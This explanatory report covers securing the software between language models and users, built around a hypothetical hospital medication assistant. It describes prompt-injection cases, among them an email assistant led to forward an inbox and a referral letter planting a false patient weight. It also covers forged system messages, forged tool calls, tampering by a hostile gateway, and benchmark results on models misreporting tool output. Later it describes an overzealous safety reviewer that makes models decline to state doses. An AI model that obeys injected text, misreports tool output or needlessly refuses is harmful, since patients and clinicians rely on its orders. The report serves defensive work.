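# Securing the Middleware Between Language Models and Users in High-Stakes Deployments

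## The software between a language model and its users

A large language model takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Almost everyone reaches a model through other software, such as a website, a phone app or a panel inside another program. Several pieces of software process each question before the model receives it and each answer before anyone reads it. Middleware is the collective name for all the software between the user and the model's weights.

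Deployments need middleware to give the model facts that training did not supply, connect it to databases and keep track of who pays. Middleware can also change what the user gets without changing the model. OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, but the company pointed out in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it covers "the model, not the entire product". Memory features, monitoring and other layers also shape what people experience.

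### A hospital assistant

A hypothetical hospital buys an assistant to draft medication orders. A doctor describes what a patient needs, the assistant looks up the chart and prepares an order, and the doctor signs it. An AI company runs the commercial model. A software vendor sells the assistant, including its wrapper, which is code that adds to or rewrites the user's prompt, or edits the model's answer. A second vendor supplies a connector to the hospital's electronic patient records. A third company runs a gateway, a service that forwards requests to one or more model providers (some papers call it an API router). The hospital is the operator, meaning the organization that runs the deployment, and some of its staff can change the assistant's settings.

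Products of this kind are already practical to build. OpenAI began offering healthcare versions of its models to outside developers on November 24, 2026, with a searchable index of medical evidence, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The company said the models do not replace professional medical judgment.

### One request, there and back

A doctor types, "Start treatment-dose enoxaparin for the patient in bed 12." Enoxaparin is an injected blood thinner. A common treatment dose is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight every twelve hours, reduced for patients with poor kidney function. This patient weighs 60 kilograms and has healthy kidneys, so the order should be for 60 milligrams every twelve hours.

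The interface is the screen and the code behind it. It receives everything the doctor types and controls everything the doctor sees, so a fault here can send the model a different question from the one on the screen, or show a different answer from the one the model returned. A model does not retain earlier messages by itself, so some component has to store them and send them again, and the interface may do this. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins for websites (a plugin is a third-party add-on that brings a model into a product or gives it new functions). Eight kept the history in the visitor's browser, where the visitor could edit it before the next request.

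The interface passes the question to the wrapper, which might turn "bed 12" into a patient number and add the doctor's department. The wrapper also attaches the system prompt, which contains instructions the operator places ahead of the user's messages and the user usually never sees. The hospital's system prompt might tell the model to draft orders for licensed clinicians and never to exceed the maximum dose in the hospital's drug list. The wrapper can read and change any part of the question. The system prompt is text that cannot read or run anything, but it influences every answer to every doctor, so changing one line of it affects far more answers than changing one question.

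Retrieval software then uses the question to search the hospital's guidelines and pastes relevant passages into the prompt. The search results determine which evidence the model has. If the search returns an outdated dosing guideline, the model uses it with no sign that a newer one exists.

The orchestrator is the code that builds the context (all the text the model receives for one request), reads the model's tool calls, runs them and returns the results. It sends the model the prompt and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. In the hospital, one tool reads a chart and another files a draft order. The records connector provides both. It is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to models through the Model Context Protocol, a common connector standard. The orchestrator can read and rewrite everything that passes through it. It can also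 cause harm more directly than any other component, because it runs tool calls under whatever logins the hospital has given it.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway handles a request after it leaves the hospital. The gateway checks who is calling, picks an account with a model provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and counts usage for billing. The hospital's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider. The whole exchange is therefore readable inside the gateway, including chart data, tool calls and any passwords. A hostile gateway could rewrite any of it, and the hospital's software could not tell the provider's answer from a substitute.

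A model takes in one continuous string of text, so software must first convert the list of messages into that string. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, a small program called the chat template does this, inserting special markers to show where one message stops and the next begins. The provider of a commercial model does the equivalent formatting on its own servers. A hospital that ran an open-weight model itself would also have to protect the chat template file, because the template can insert, drop or relabel text after every other component has finished with it.

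The model cannot open a chart itself, so it generates a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and its arguments. Here, those are the chart-reading function and the patient number. The call goes back through the gateway to the orchestrator, which runs it. The connector reads the chart and returns the patient's weight and kidney results, which can be wrong. The orchestrator adds them to the conversation and sends it all back through the gateway to the model. The model's second tool call files a draft order for 60 milligrams. On the third round trip through the gateway, the model writes a sentence telling the doctor that the draft is ready.

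Nothing in a tool call shows whether the model deliberately chose to make it. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat a correctly formatted tool call word for word. The model did, and the orchestrator ran the call. They reproduced the behavior on six orchestration frameworks and argue that tools should treat the arguments they receive as untrusted, however well formed.

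Before the answer reaches the user, an output filter scans it for problems such as forbidden content or another patient's name, and blocks or edits what it finds. The filter can also cause harm if, for example, it trims long replies and cuts the sentence about kidney function but leaves the dose.

### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

The model receives instructions and information in the same string, so it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message. The message tells the assistant to forward the entire inbox to an outside address, and the assistant does so. Injection is direct when the person using the application types the text, and indirect when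 the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. In the hospital, a referral letter scanned into a chart could contain a line telling any AI system to record the patient's weight as 90 kilograms.

Screening for such text is difficult because, as *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) explains, whether a message is an instruction or data depends on context. The same email can be plain information in one conversation and an implied order in another.

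Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI traced the problem to models giving a stranger's text the same priority as the system prompt. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. In their remedy, the instruction hierarchy, developers train the model to prioritize messages by source. When instructions were compatible, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across several ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text.

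Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's order as system, developer, user, tool. In OpenAI's usage a "system" message comes from OpenAI and a "developer" message from whoever built the application, so the hospital's system prompt travels as a developer message. They state the rule formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that the *i*-th role permits, counting down from the top. Then

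*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some response satisfies both, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if none does.

Suppose the hospital's prompt permits only doses up to the listed maximum. If a doctor asks for the order summarized in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so it complies. If a letter in the chart contains an instruction to give three times the maximum, the model can't follow both the letter and the prompt, so it should ignore the letter. OpenAI rewrote much of its Model Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

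### Why the hierarchy gives middleware its power

The rule ranks messages by their labels, which the middleware writes. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege by the trust that the system or its designer assigns to the source. The model has no separate evidence of where a message came from. According to OpenAI, the application sets each message's role, and developers may send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that no model produced. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and the model has no information about what they see. So if the wrapper adds to or changes what the doctor typed, the model receives only the result, and the doctor cannot see it.

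Better training on the hierarchy therefore does little against a corrupted wrapper, and could make the model follow the wrapper's instructions more reliably. Guo and colleagues raised one model's resistance to skilled human attackers from 63.8% to 88.2%, but in those attacks the hostile text sat in a lower-ranking message. A line in the hospital's system prompt telling the model to round doses up outranks the doctor's messages. The model still has some protection, because OpenAI's rules rank above the operator's and its Model Spec allows a model to set aside an instruction that looks like a mistake. The model might set aside an instruction that produced a tenfold overdose, but probably not one that raised doses by a fifth and was worded as hospital policy. The hierarchy also has no effect on a component that edits the answer after the model has written it.

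Kaya and colleagues found that when a plugin left the conversation history in the browser, visitors could forge system messages. Forged histories made attacks three to eight times more effective at eliciting unintended behavior, such as writing code. Most of the plugins also pasted outside content into the prompt without the tool label that marks it as low-trust. In the experiments, injected text got chatbots to perform unauthorized tasks in 25–100% of cases when role boundaries were broken, compared with 0–25% when they were intact.

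Even when text is correctly labeled, models sometimes follow lower-ranking text over higher-ranking text. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between the two. On average, models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user 84.6% of the time, and the user's task over text planted in a tool result 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted every planted instruction. Models refused to close other people's support tickets 94.0% of the time, but resisted instructions to misreport a tool's output only 45.4% of the time. Misreporting is the more worrying failure for a medication assistant, because a false weight can harm a patient even if the assistant takes no forbidden action.

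### Four sources of failure

Suppose the draft order reads 132 milligrams instead of 60. Four quite different things could have gone wrong.

It may be an honest mistake. Since an update, the records connector has returned weight in pounds without a unit, and the model read 132 pounds as 132 kilograms. The plugin flaws that Kaya and colleagues found were also oversights, and the maker of the most widely used plugin fixed its critical flaws after the researchers reported them.

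An outside attacker has no legitimate access and must get text or code into the system, for instance through the referral letter. A dishonest supplier, such as the company that sells the wrapper or runs the gateway, already has access. It writes its own code, controls how much of it the hospital can inspect, and can make the code behave well whenever someone seems to be testing it. An insider works at the hospital or a supplier and misuses permission to change a component, perhaps by editing the system prompt. xAI blamed an unauthorized prompt edit for political posts by its chatbot Grok in May 2025.

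A defense against one source may do nothing about another. Screening documents for planted instructions hinders the outsider but not the insider. A routine test with known patients would expose the pounds error, which appears every time, but could miss a supplier's code that changes one order in a thousand. The sources also combine, as in the plugin study, where the makers' oversight let an outsider forge system messages.

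### What makes a deployment high-stakes

If a visitor tricks a shop's chatbot into writing code, the shop pays some extra usage fees. Three properties make a failure much more serious, and the hospital assistant has all of them.

The first is that its acts are consequential or hard to reverse. For example, staff can delete a draft order but can't take back a dose once it has been injected. Model developers train models to be cautious about such acts, but operators should not rely too heavily on that training, because Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's 2026 revision changed its guidance on controlling side effects from a rule that nobody can override to a default that a user can.

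Users may also be unable to check the answer. A patient at home has little chance of spotting a wrong dose. A doctor can recalculate the dose, but will use the patient's weight shown on the screen. If that weight came through the same faulty connector, the doctor's result will match the wrong dose.

Finally, the system holds privileged data or credentials. The connector's login may open every chart in the hospital, although the task needs only one. Anyone who takes over the connector gets the same access.

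## Listing every component and who answers for it

The hospital may have signed a contract only with the assistant vendor, but the order for bed 12 passed through software from four companies. An inventory lists every component that can read or change a request or an answer, and names the organization that runs it. Without an inventory, the hospital may not learn that a gateway exists until it fails.

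### Building the inventory

The inventory should start from real traffic, because a vendor's architecture diagram shows the intended design and may omit an analytics service or a backup model. Staff can create a fictitious patient whose name appears nowhere else, ask the assistant for an order, and record what passes at each hop. The browser's developer tools show what leaves the interface, the hospital's outbound proxy shows which outside addresses its servers contact, and the connector's log shows which parts of the chart it opened. Comparing the text entering and leaving a component shows what the component changed. If the invented name turns up at an unlisted address, the inventory is missing an entry.

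The hospital cannot observe some hops directly, because the wrapper and orchestrator run in the vendor's cloud and the encrypted connection to the model provider starts inside the gateway. Staff have to ask those companies for their logs of the test request, and should mark the resulting entries as supplier statements, not observations. They also need to capture more than one request, because some components act only in special circumstances. For example, some products summarize a long conversation before the model reads it, and a gateway may switch to another model when the model provider has an outage.

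Traffic does not reveal the packages inside each component. The orchestrator loads packages, which load others, and all of them usually run with the orchestrator's access. The best record of these indirect dependencies is a lockfile, which pins every package to an exact version. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three popular inventory tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects with lockfiles. On the JavaScript projects, cdxgen listed 98.7% of the packages, Syft 43.8% and Trivy 32.7%. Syft and Trivy scored low because they leave out development packages, which programmers use to build and test the software. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development ones. This omission matters because attackers have gained access through development packages.

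Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty list, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that the program has no dependencies. The hospital should therefore ask for the lockfile of every release, run two tools on it and investigate the differences. The longer list may be less accurate. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared tools on Python, the language of most AI systems, and on Java. GitHub's tool reported more components than Microsoft's in both languages, but Microsoft's was more accurate.

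For each component, staff then record:

- the operator, meaning the organization that runs it
- the version, which for a hosted model should be a dated release, not a general name that the provider can point at a newer model
- the update channel, including whether a new version can arrive without the hospital's approval
- what it can read and what it can change
- its credentials
- its authority to act, meaning the effects it can cause without a person's agreement

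Suppliers will leave some questions unanswered. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and 17 partner bodies, recommends that an SBOM state whether its author does not know a missing fact or is withholding it. The same rule works well here, because the hospital can negotiate for information that a supplier is withholding.

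### The finished table

The versions and settings below are invented. The components are listed in order of the worst harm each could do if hostile or badly broken. The order doesn't account for likelihood, because the hospital has little evidence about whether a supplier would be dishonest.

| Rank | Component | Operator | Version and update channel | Can read | Can change | Credentials and authority | Worst harm |
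|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Assistant vendor | 4.2; vendor updates its cloud without asking | Conversation, chart data, tool results | All of these | Connector login and gateway key; runs every tool call | Wrong orders for any patient, with a false explanation to match |
| 2 | Records connector (MCP server) | Connector vendor; hospital hosts it | 1.9; hospital installs updates | Every chart | Chart data it returns, draft orders | Records-system login; files draft orders | False weights that the doctor also sees; theft of all charts |
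| 3 | Gateway | Gateway company | Withheld; company updates at will | All traffic to and from the model | All of it | Model-provider key; no hospital login | Forged tool calls; leaked chart data |
| 4 | Model and its formatting software | AI company | Dated release; provider gives notice of retirement | The whole prompt | Answers and tool calls | None; can only propose tool calls | Wrong doses |
| 5 | Wrapper | Assistant vendor | 4.2; arrives with the orchestrator | Question and answer | Both | None | Wrong patient number or altered dose |
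| 6 | System prompt | Hospital pharmacy staff | Revision 31; edits take effect at once | Nothing | Influences every answer | None | One bad line shifts doses for all patients |
| 7 | Retrieval software and guideline index | Assistant vendor; hospital supplies the guidelines | 3.1; monthly rebuild of the index | Question and guidelines | Evidence in the prompt | Read-only login to the guideline store | Outdated dosing advice |
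| 8 | Interface | Assistant vendor | 4.2; browser loads the latest copy | What the doctor types and sees | Both | Doctor's assistant session; cannot sign orders | Altered question; hidden warning |
| 9 | Output filter | Assistant vendor | 2.0; hospital administrators set its thresholds | Finished answer | Finished answer | None | Missing warning |

The orchestrator comes first because it can alter the chart data, the order and the message to the doctor so that all three agree. The gateway has no hospital login, but it can forge a tool call that the orchestrator will run. Each component's row can link to a list of its packages, so packages do not need their own rows. A package takes the rank of the component that loads it.

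Small design choices can change the order of the table. The interface ranks low only because doctors in this hospital sign orders in the records system, which displays the order again. If they signed inside the assistant, the interface could show 60 milligrams and submit 132, so it would rank near the top.

### What a bill of materials contains

Suppliers can provide part of this information as a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software or an AI system. The version for ordinary software is called a software bill of materials (SBOM). When researchers announce a flaw in a package, an organization with SBOMs can search them to find which of its products contain it.

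Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) made version 1.7 a formal standard, which covers online services and machine-learning models as well as packages. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project, which released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only (SPDX, 2026). According to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026), version 3.1 adds sections for services, supply chains and operations, and updates those for AI and datasets.

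Official guidance on AI systems is recent. Participants at a government supply-chain meeting in July 2025 complained that everybody was listing AI components differently, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026). The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies had outlined a shared approach that June, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it in May 2026 with a voluntary list of minimum contents. The list has seven groups of entries:

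- the bill of materials itself, including its author and signature
- the system as a whole, including data flows and connections to outside services
- models
- datasets
- infrastructure, including the tools the system uses
- security controls, such as input and output filters
- performance and security measurements

CISA's guidance of July 2026 covers all software but leaves AI-specific entries to the G7 document. It says that an SBOM should list indirect dependencies at every depth, where the 2021 version called for only the top level, and that each release should have a new SBOM. It also adds a field for the author's digital signature, which shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete. Provenance records provide separate evidence of how a supplier built each component.

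### What it usually leaves out

Prompts are the most important omission for middleware. The G7 list has no entry for a system prompt or a chat template, and CISA allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code. A supplier could therefore follow both documents without listing the text that contains the model's dosing instructions.

Even when a format has room for a template, the entry may contain little information about it. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends listing prompt and chat templates as components, but its worked example identifies the chat template only as "ChatML", the name of a common format. If an attacker edited the template file, the entry would stay the same. A cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, would expose the edit.

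Remote tools pose a different problem because an SBOM can give the name and version of the records connector's package, but not the tool descriptions that the connector sends to the model. The model chooses tools by reading those descriptions. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes listing each tool's description, its parameters and any approval step. *AgentFlow* (2026) would add which agents can call which tools and which tools reach which resources. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that also covers system prompts and the initial contents of memory. These are research proposals, and a hospital cannot yet expect suppliers to provide such inventories.

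The authority column has no standard counterpart in the official lists either. The G7 group considered an entry for how much a system decides by itself, which would help estimate the damage from a compromise, but left it out. The next version of CycloneDX, 2.0, may help because it can record which tools an agent may call, where a person must approve, and what the agent has done. OWASP scheduled it for fall 2026, with formal approval expected in December.

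A document that suppliers issue once per release won't reflect settings that change at run time. A pharmacist can edit the system prompt, or the gateway company can change its backup model, without anyone issuing a new version of any package. The hospital can detect changes to the prompt, the tool descriptions and the settings it can reach by storing hashes of them and recomputing the hashes every day.

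Existing bills of materials also have many blanks. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated them for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Datasets appeared in 39% of the documents and safety-risk assessments in 10%. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. No document included intended use or degree of autonomy, which may be due to the generating tool as much as to the people who published the models.

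For ordinary software, the weakest entry is the supplier's name, which is also the entry that matters most for responsibility. None of the three tools that Prado and colleagues tested ever filled it in. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it evaluated was less than 20% accurate on suppliers. So the hospital will have to complete the "operator" column by hand.

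### Legal roles in the European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Here the assistant vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The connector and gateway companies supply the provider, which answers for the whole system.

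An integrator, a company that assembles or adapts other companies' systems, becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, meaning that it makes a change which the original assessment did not foresee and which affects compliance or the intended purpose
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

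The last case can require only a prompt. Suppose an integrator buys a general office assistant, writes a system prompt that turns it into a tool for drafting medication orders, and sells it to hospitals. The model and code are unchanged, but the integrator is probably now the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must give the integrator information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out such a conversion. For an integrator to become the provider of the model itself, European Commission guidelines from 2025 set an indicative threshold of one-third of the computing power used in the original training, which is far more than any wrapper uses.

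Whether the assistant counts as high-risk under the AI Act depends on medical-device law. EU rules put software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, which requires approval by an outside assessment body, and the AI Act treats AI in such devices as high-risk. The general model is not a medical device if its developer did not intend it for medical use, so the assistant vendor, as the device's manufacturer, must show that the product is safe with that model inside it. If the developer updates the model, the vendor may have to reassess the device. A hospital that builds a tool only for its own patients has a separate, lighter route under device law, and should get legal advice on how the AI Act then applies.

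According to the legal-news site National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "AI Omnibus", took effect on July 27, 2026 and moved the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in employment and education, to December 2, 2027. High-risk AI embedded in regulated products has until August 2, 2028, the leasing-industry association Leaseurope reported. Medical devices belong to this later group. The Act's transparency duties still apply from August 2, 2026, the law firm COBALT noted. These include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that matters more for an assistant that talks to patients.

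The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software that connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notice. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The Act's main duties, including an SBOM, start on December 11, 2027. The SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, so it may be much shallower than the one CISA recommends.

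The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device regulation, so it does not apply to the assistant itself. It probably applies to a connector that its maker also sells separately for general use, but usually not to a gateway that customers reach only as an online service. The Act's reporting duty is limited to security problems. If the connector starts returning weights in pounds by mistake, its maker has nothing to report under the Act, although the assistant vendor would have to report any resulting serious injury under device law.

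Injured patients can also claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. They can claim from the maker of a defective component as well as from the maker of the whole product.

### Legal roles in the United States

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Middleware can determine whether a product meets this condition. An assistant that shows the patient's weight, kidney results and the relevant guideline is more likely to meet it than one whose output filter removes everything but the dose. If the assistant is a medical device and can connect to the internet, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires an SBOM in the application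 to market it. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance, which helps vendors whose model providers release frequent updates.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act barely cover middleware. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. RAISE, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold. A firm that writes wrappers or runs a gateway is not covered just because it connects to such a model. Both laws may apply to the AI company in the hospital's table, but they would do little for the hospital. SB 53's reportable incidents include catastrophic harm and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control over a model, but not a wrong dose from a faulty connector.

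| Organization | Components | Likely EU role | Likely US role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | System prompt, settings | AI Act deployer; provider if it substantially modifies the assistant | Device user |
| Assistant vendor | Orchestrator, wrapper, retrieval, interface, output filter | AI Act provider; device manufacturer | Device manufacturer, unless the exclusion applies |
| Connector vendor | Records connector | Supplier to the provider; Cyber Resilience Act manufacturer if it sells the connector separately | Mainly contractual duties |
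| Gateway company | Gateway | Supplier to the provider | Mainly contractual duties |
| AI company | Model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Frontier developer under SB 53 and RAISE, if large enough |

### Contract terms that fill the gaps

The gateway company's component is the third most dangerous in the hospital's inventory, but the company has some of the lightest legal duties. From August 2028 the AI Act will require the assistant vendor to have written agreements with its suppliers about information and technical access, but the hospital will not be a party to them. The hospital therefore needs its own terms with the assistant vendor, and a clause requiring the vendor to impose the same terms on its suppliers.

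The first term is notice of changes. Many software contracts define a change as a new release, which leaves out much of what can alter an answer. The definition should name model versions, vendor-written prompts, tool descriptions, gateway routing and filter thresholds. Thirty days' notice might be enough for the hospital to repeat its tests. Except for urgent security fixes, the hospital should be able to keep the old version until those tests pass.

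The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. Logs in the vendor's cloud may not count as under the hospital's control unless the contract gives the hospital access to them. For each request, the logs should contain the text entering and leaving every component, the versions in use, all tool calls and a request number shared across components. Without that number, staff may be unable to match the gateway's record of an order to the connector's. The logs will contain patient data, so the contract should also limit who can read them.

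Audit rights should let the hospital, or an independent expert, inspect code, settings and change records, although what an audit can establish depends on how much the supplier reveals. The rights must extend to subcontractors, because a right to inspect the assistant vendor does not cover the gateway company.

Privacy law already requires some disclosure of subcontractors. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorization before subcontracting the work. The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, requires written agreements down the chain of companies that handle patient data. Neither rule covers a firm that writes the vendor's prompts but never receives a patient's record, even though that firm could change every dose. The contract should name every company in the "operator" column, including any reseller behind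 the gateway, and give the hospital notice and a right to object before the vendor replaces one. The simplest way to do this is to attach the inventory to the contract and require the vendor to keep it up to date, so that an unlisted component is a breach of contract.

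## Testing the whole system instead of the model alone

The inventory lists everything that could change an order for bed 12. To find out whether anything does, the hospital has to test the assistant through the screen its doctors use. Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and developers usually send the questions straight to the model, which tests only one of the nine components in the inventory.

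### How splitting a question lowered safety scores

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much the surrounding software matters. Six models answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. A scaffold is an orchestrator together with its built-in prompts. The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, common misconceptions, over-refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analyzed 60,112 scored answers. The scaffolds worked as follows:

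- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first copy's draft, which the first may then revise.
- Map-reduce has the model split a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate "worker" call, and combines the results in a final call.

Models gave safe answers, as each benchmark defines them, 75.9% of the time when called directly and 68.6% under map-reduce. That is a drop of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

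To find the cause, Gringras recorded the text entering each call. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and in half of the 150 traced runs the original question contained lettered options. The splitting step dropped nearly all of these options, which appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The final call received the options but had to choose between them using the workers' answers to what had become a different question. The system didn't crash, and 91.9% of the errors under map-reduce were confident wrong answers, so a user would have had no warning.

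Gringras then pasted the options back into every worker's prompt and ran 200 questions on five models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, a recovery of 91% of the loss. Recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The missing options explain most of the fall in some models and none of it in another. Longer reasoning does not explain the rest, because scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when Gringras asked five models to reason step by step without splitting the question.

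A medication assistant could lose information in the same way. If its orchestrator splits the enoxaparin request into one question about the usual dose and another about the patient's weight, the kidney results may reach neither worker.

The average also conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with multi-agent | Change with map-reduce |
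|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus resist the user's opinion 16.8 points less often and Llama 4 resist it 18.8 points more often. A vendor that replaces the model behind an orchestrator therefore cannot assume that its earlier test results still hold.

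### Scaffolds that made little difference

The other two scaffolds each lowered the pooled score by 0.8 points. Gringras had set a margin of 2 points in advance and ran an equivalence test, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie inside the margin. Both intervals did. This is evidence that the average effect is small, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect. Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. An operator should not presume that middleware makes a model less safe.

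However, a 0.5% share of the variance is compatible with one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so individual answers vary widely, with a variance of about 0.19. Three configurations near 75% and one near 69% have a variance of about 0.0009 between them, which is roughly 0.5% of the total.

Pooling also hid a large effect of the multi-agent critic. The critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and raised it slightly on questions where the right answer was "unknown". The wording of the review instructions seems to matter more than the number of steps. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the same four calls and changed only their instructions. Mild instructions moved bias scores by less than 4 points, while aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered them in all six models, by 2.3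 to 22.0 points. If a hospital adds an overzealous safety reviewer, the assistant might decline to state a dose even when the chart contains everything it needs.

These scaffolds were simple and did not use retrieval. Details of the code may matter more than the type of scaffold. In a small test on 50 bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's score by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular orchestration framework, also gave its workers the original question, and it lowered the score by 4 points. A buyer who read "map-reduce" in a supplier's documentation could not have known which result to expect.

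### The same attack in two places

Security tests can similarly miss weaknesses when they try an attack through only one component. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The researchers placed identical hostile text in either a tool's output or its description and kept everything else the same.

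In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that looked safer in one test looked less safe in the other. About 39 pairs would change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank in one test barely predicted its rank in the other. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% of the time through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%.

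Testing tool output alone underestimated the higher of the two risks by a median of only 1.4 points. The average was 9.1 points because two models accounted for most of the total. A buyer can't know in advance whether its model is one of the exceptions, though results from other kinds of task help somewhat. When Sakib and colleagues used three sets of tasks to predict which route would be riskier on the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time.

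Defenses showed the same pattern. Repeating the user's instruction, or marking outside text as untrusted, greatly reduced attacks through tool output, but attacks through tool descriptions remained a much greater risk. A filter that also took descriptions into account reduced both kinds of attack. The hospital should therefore plant the same test instruction in a scanned referral letter and in a tool description from the records connector.

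### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse, although the models had not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the surrounding product. Developers whose software called the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no effect.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks, but it judged the extra speed worth it. The company misjudged how much users would mind, and it reversed the change on April 7 after they objected.

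The second change, on March 26, was supposed to make Claude Code delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

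The third was an instruction, in the system prompt from April 16, to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing had found no problem. Anthropic later removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

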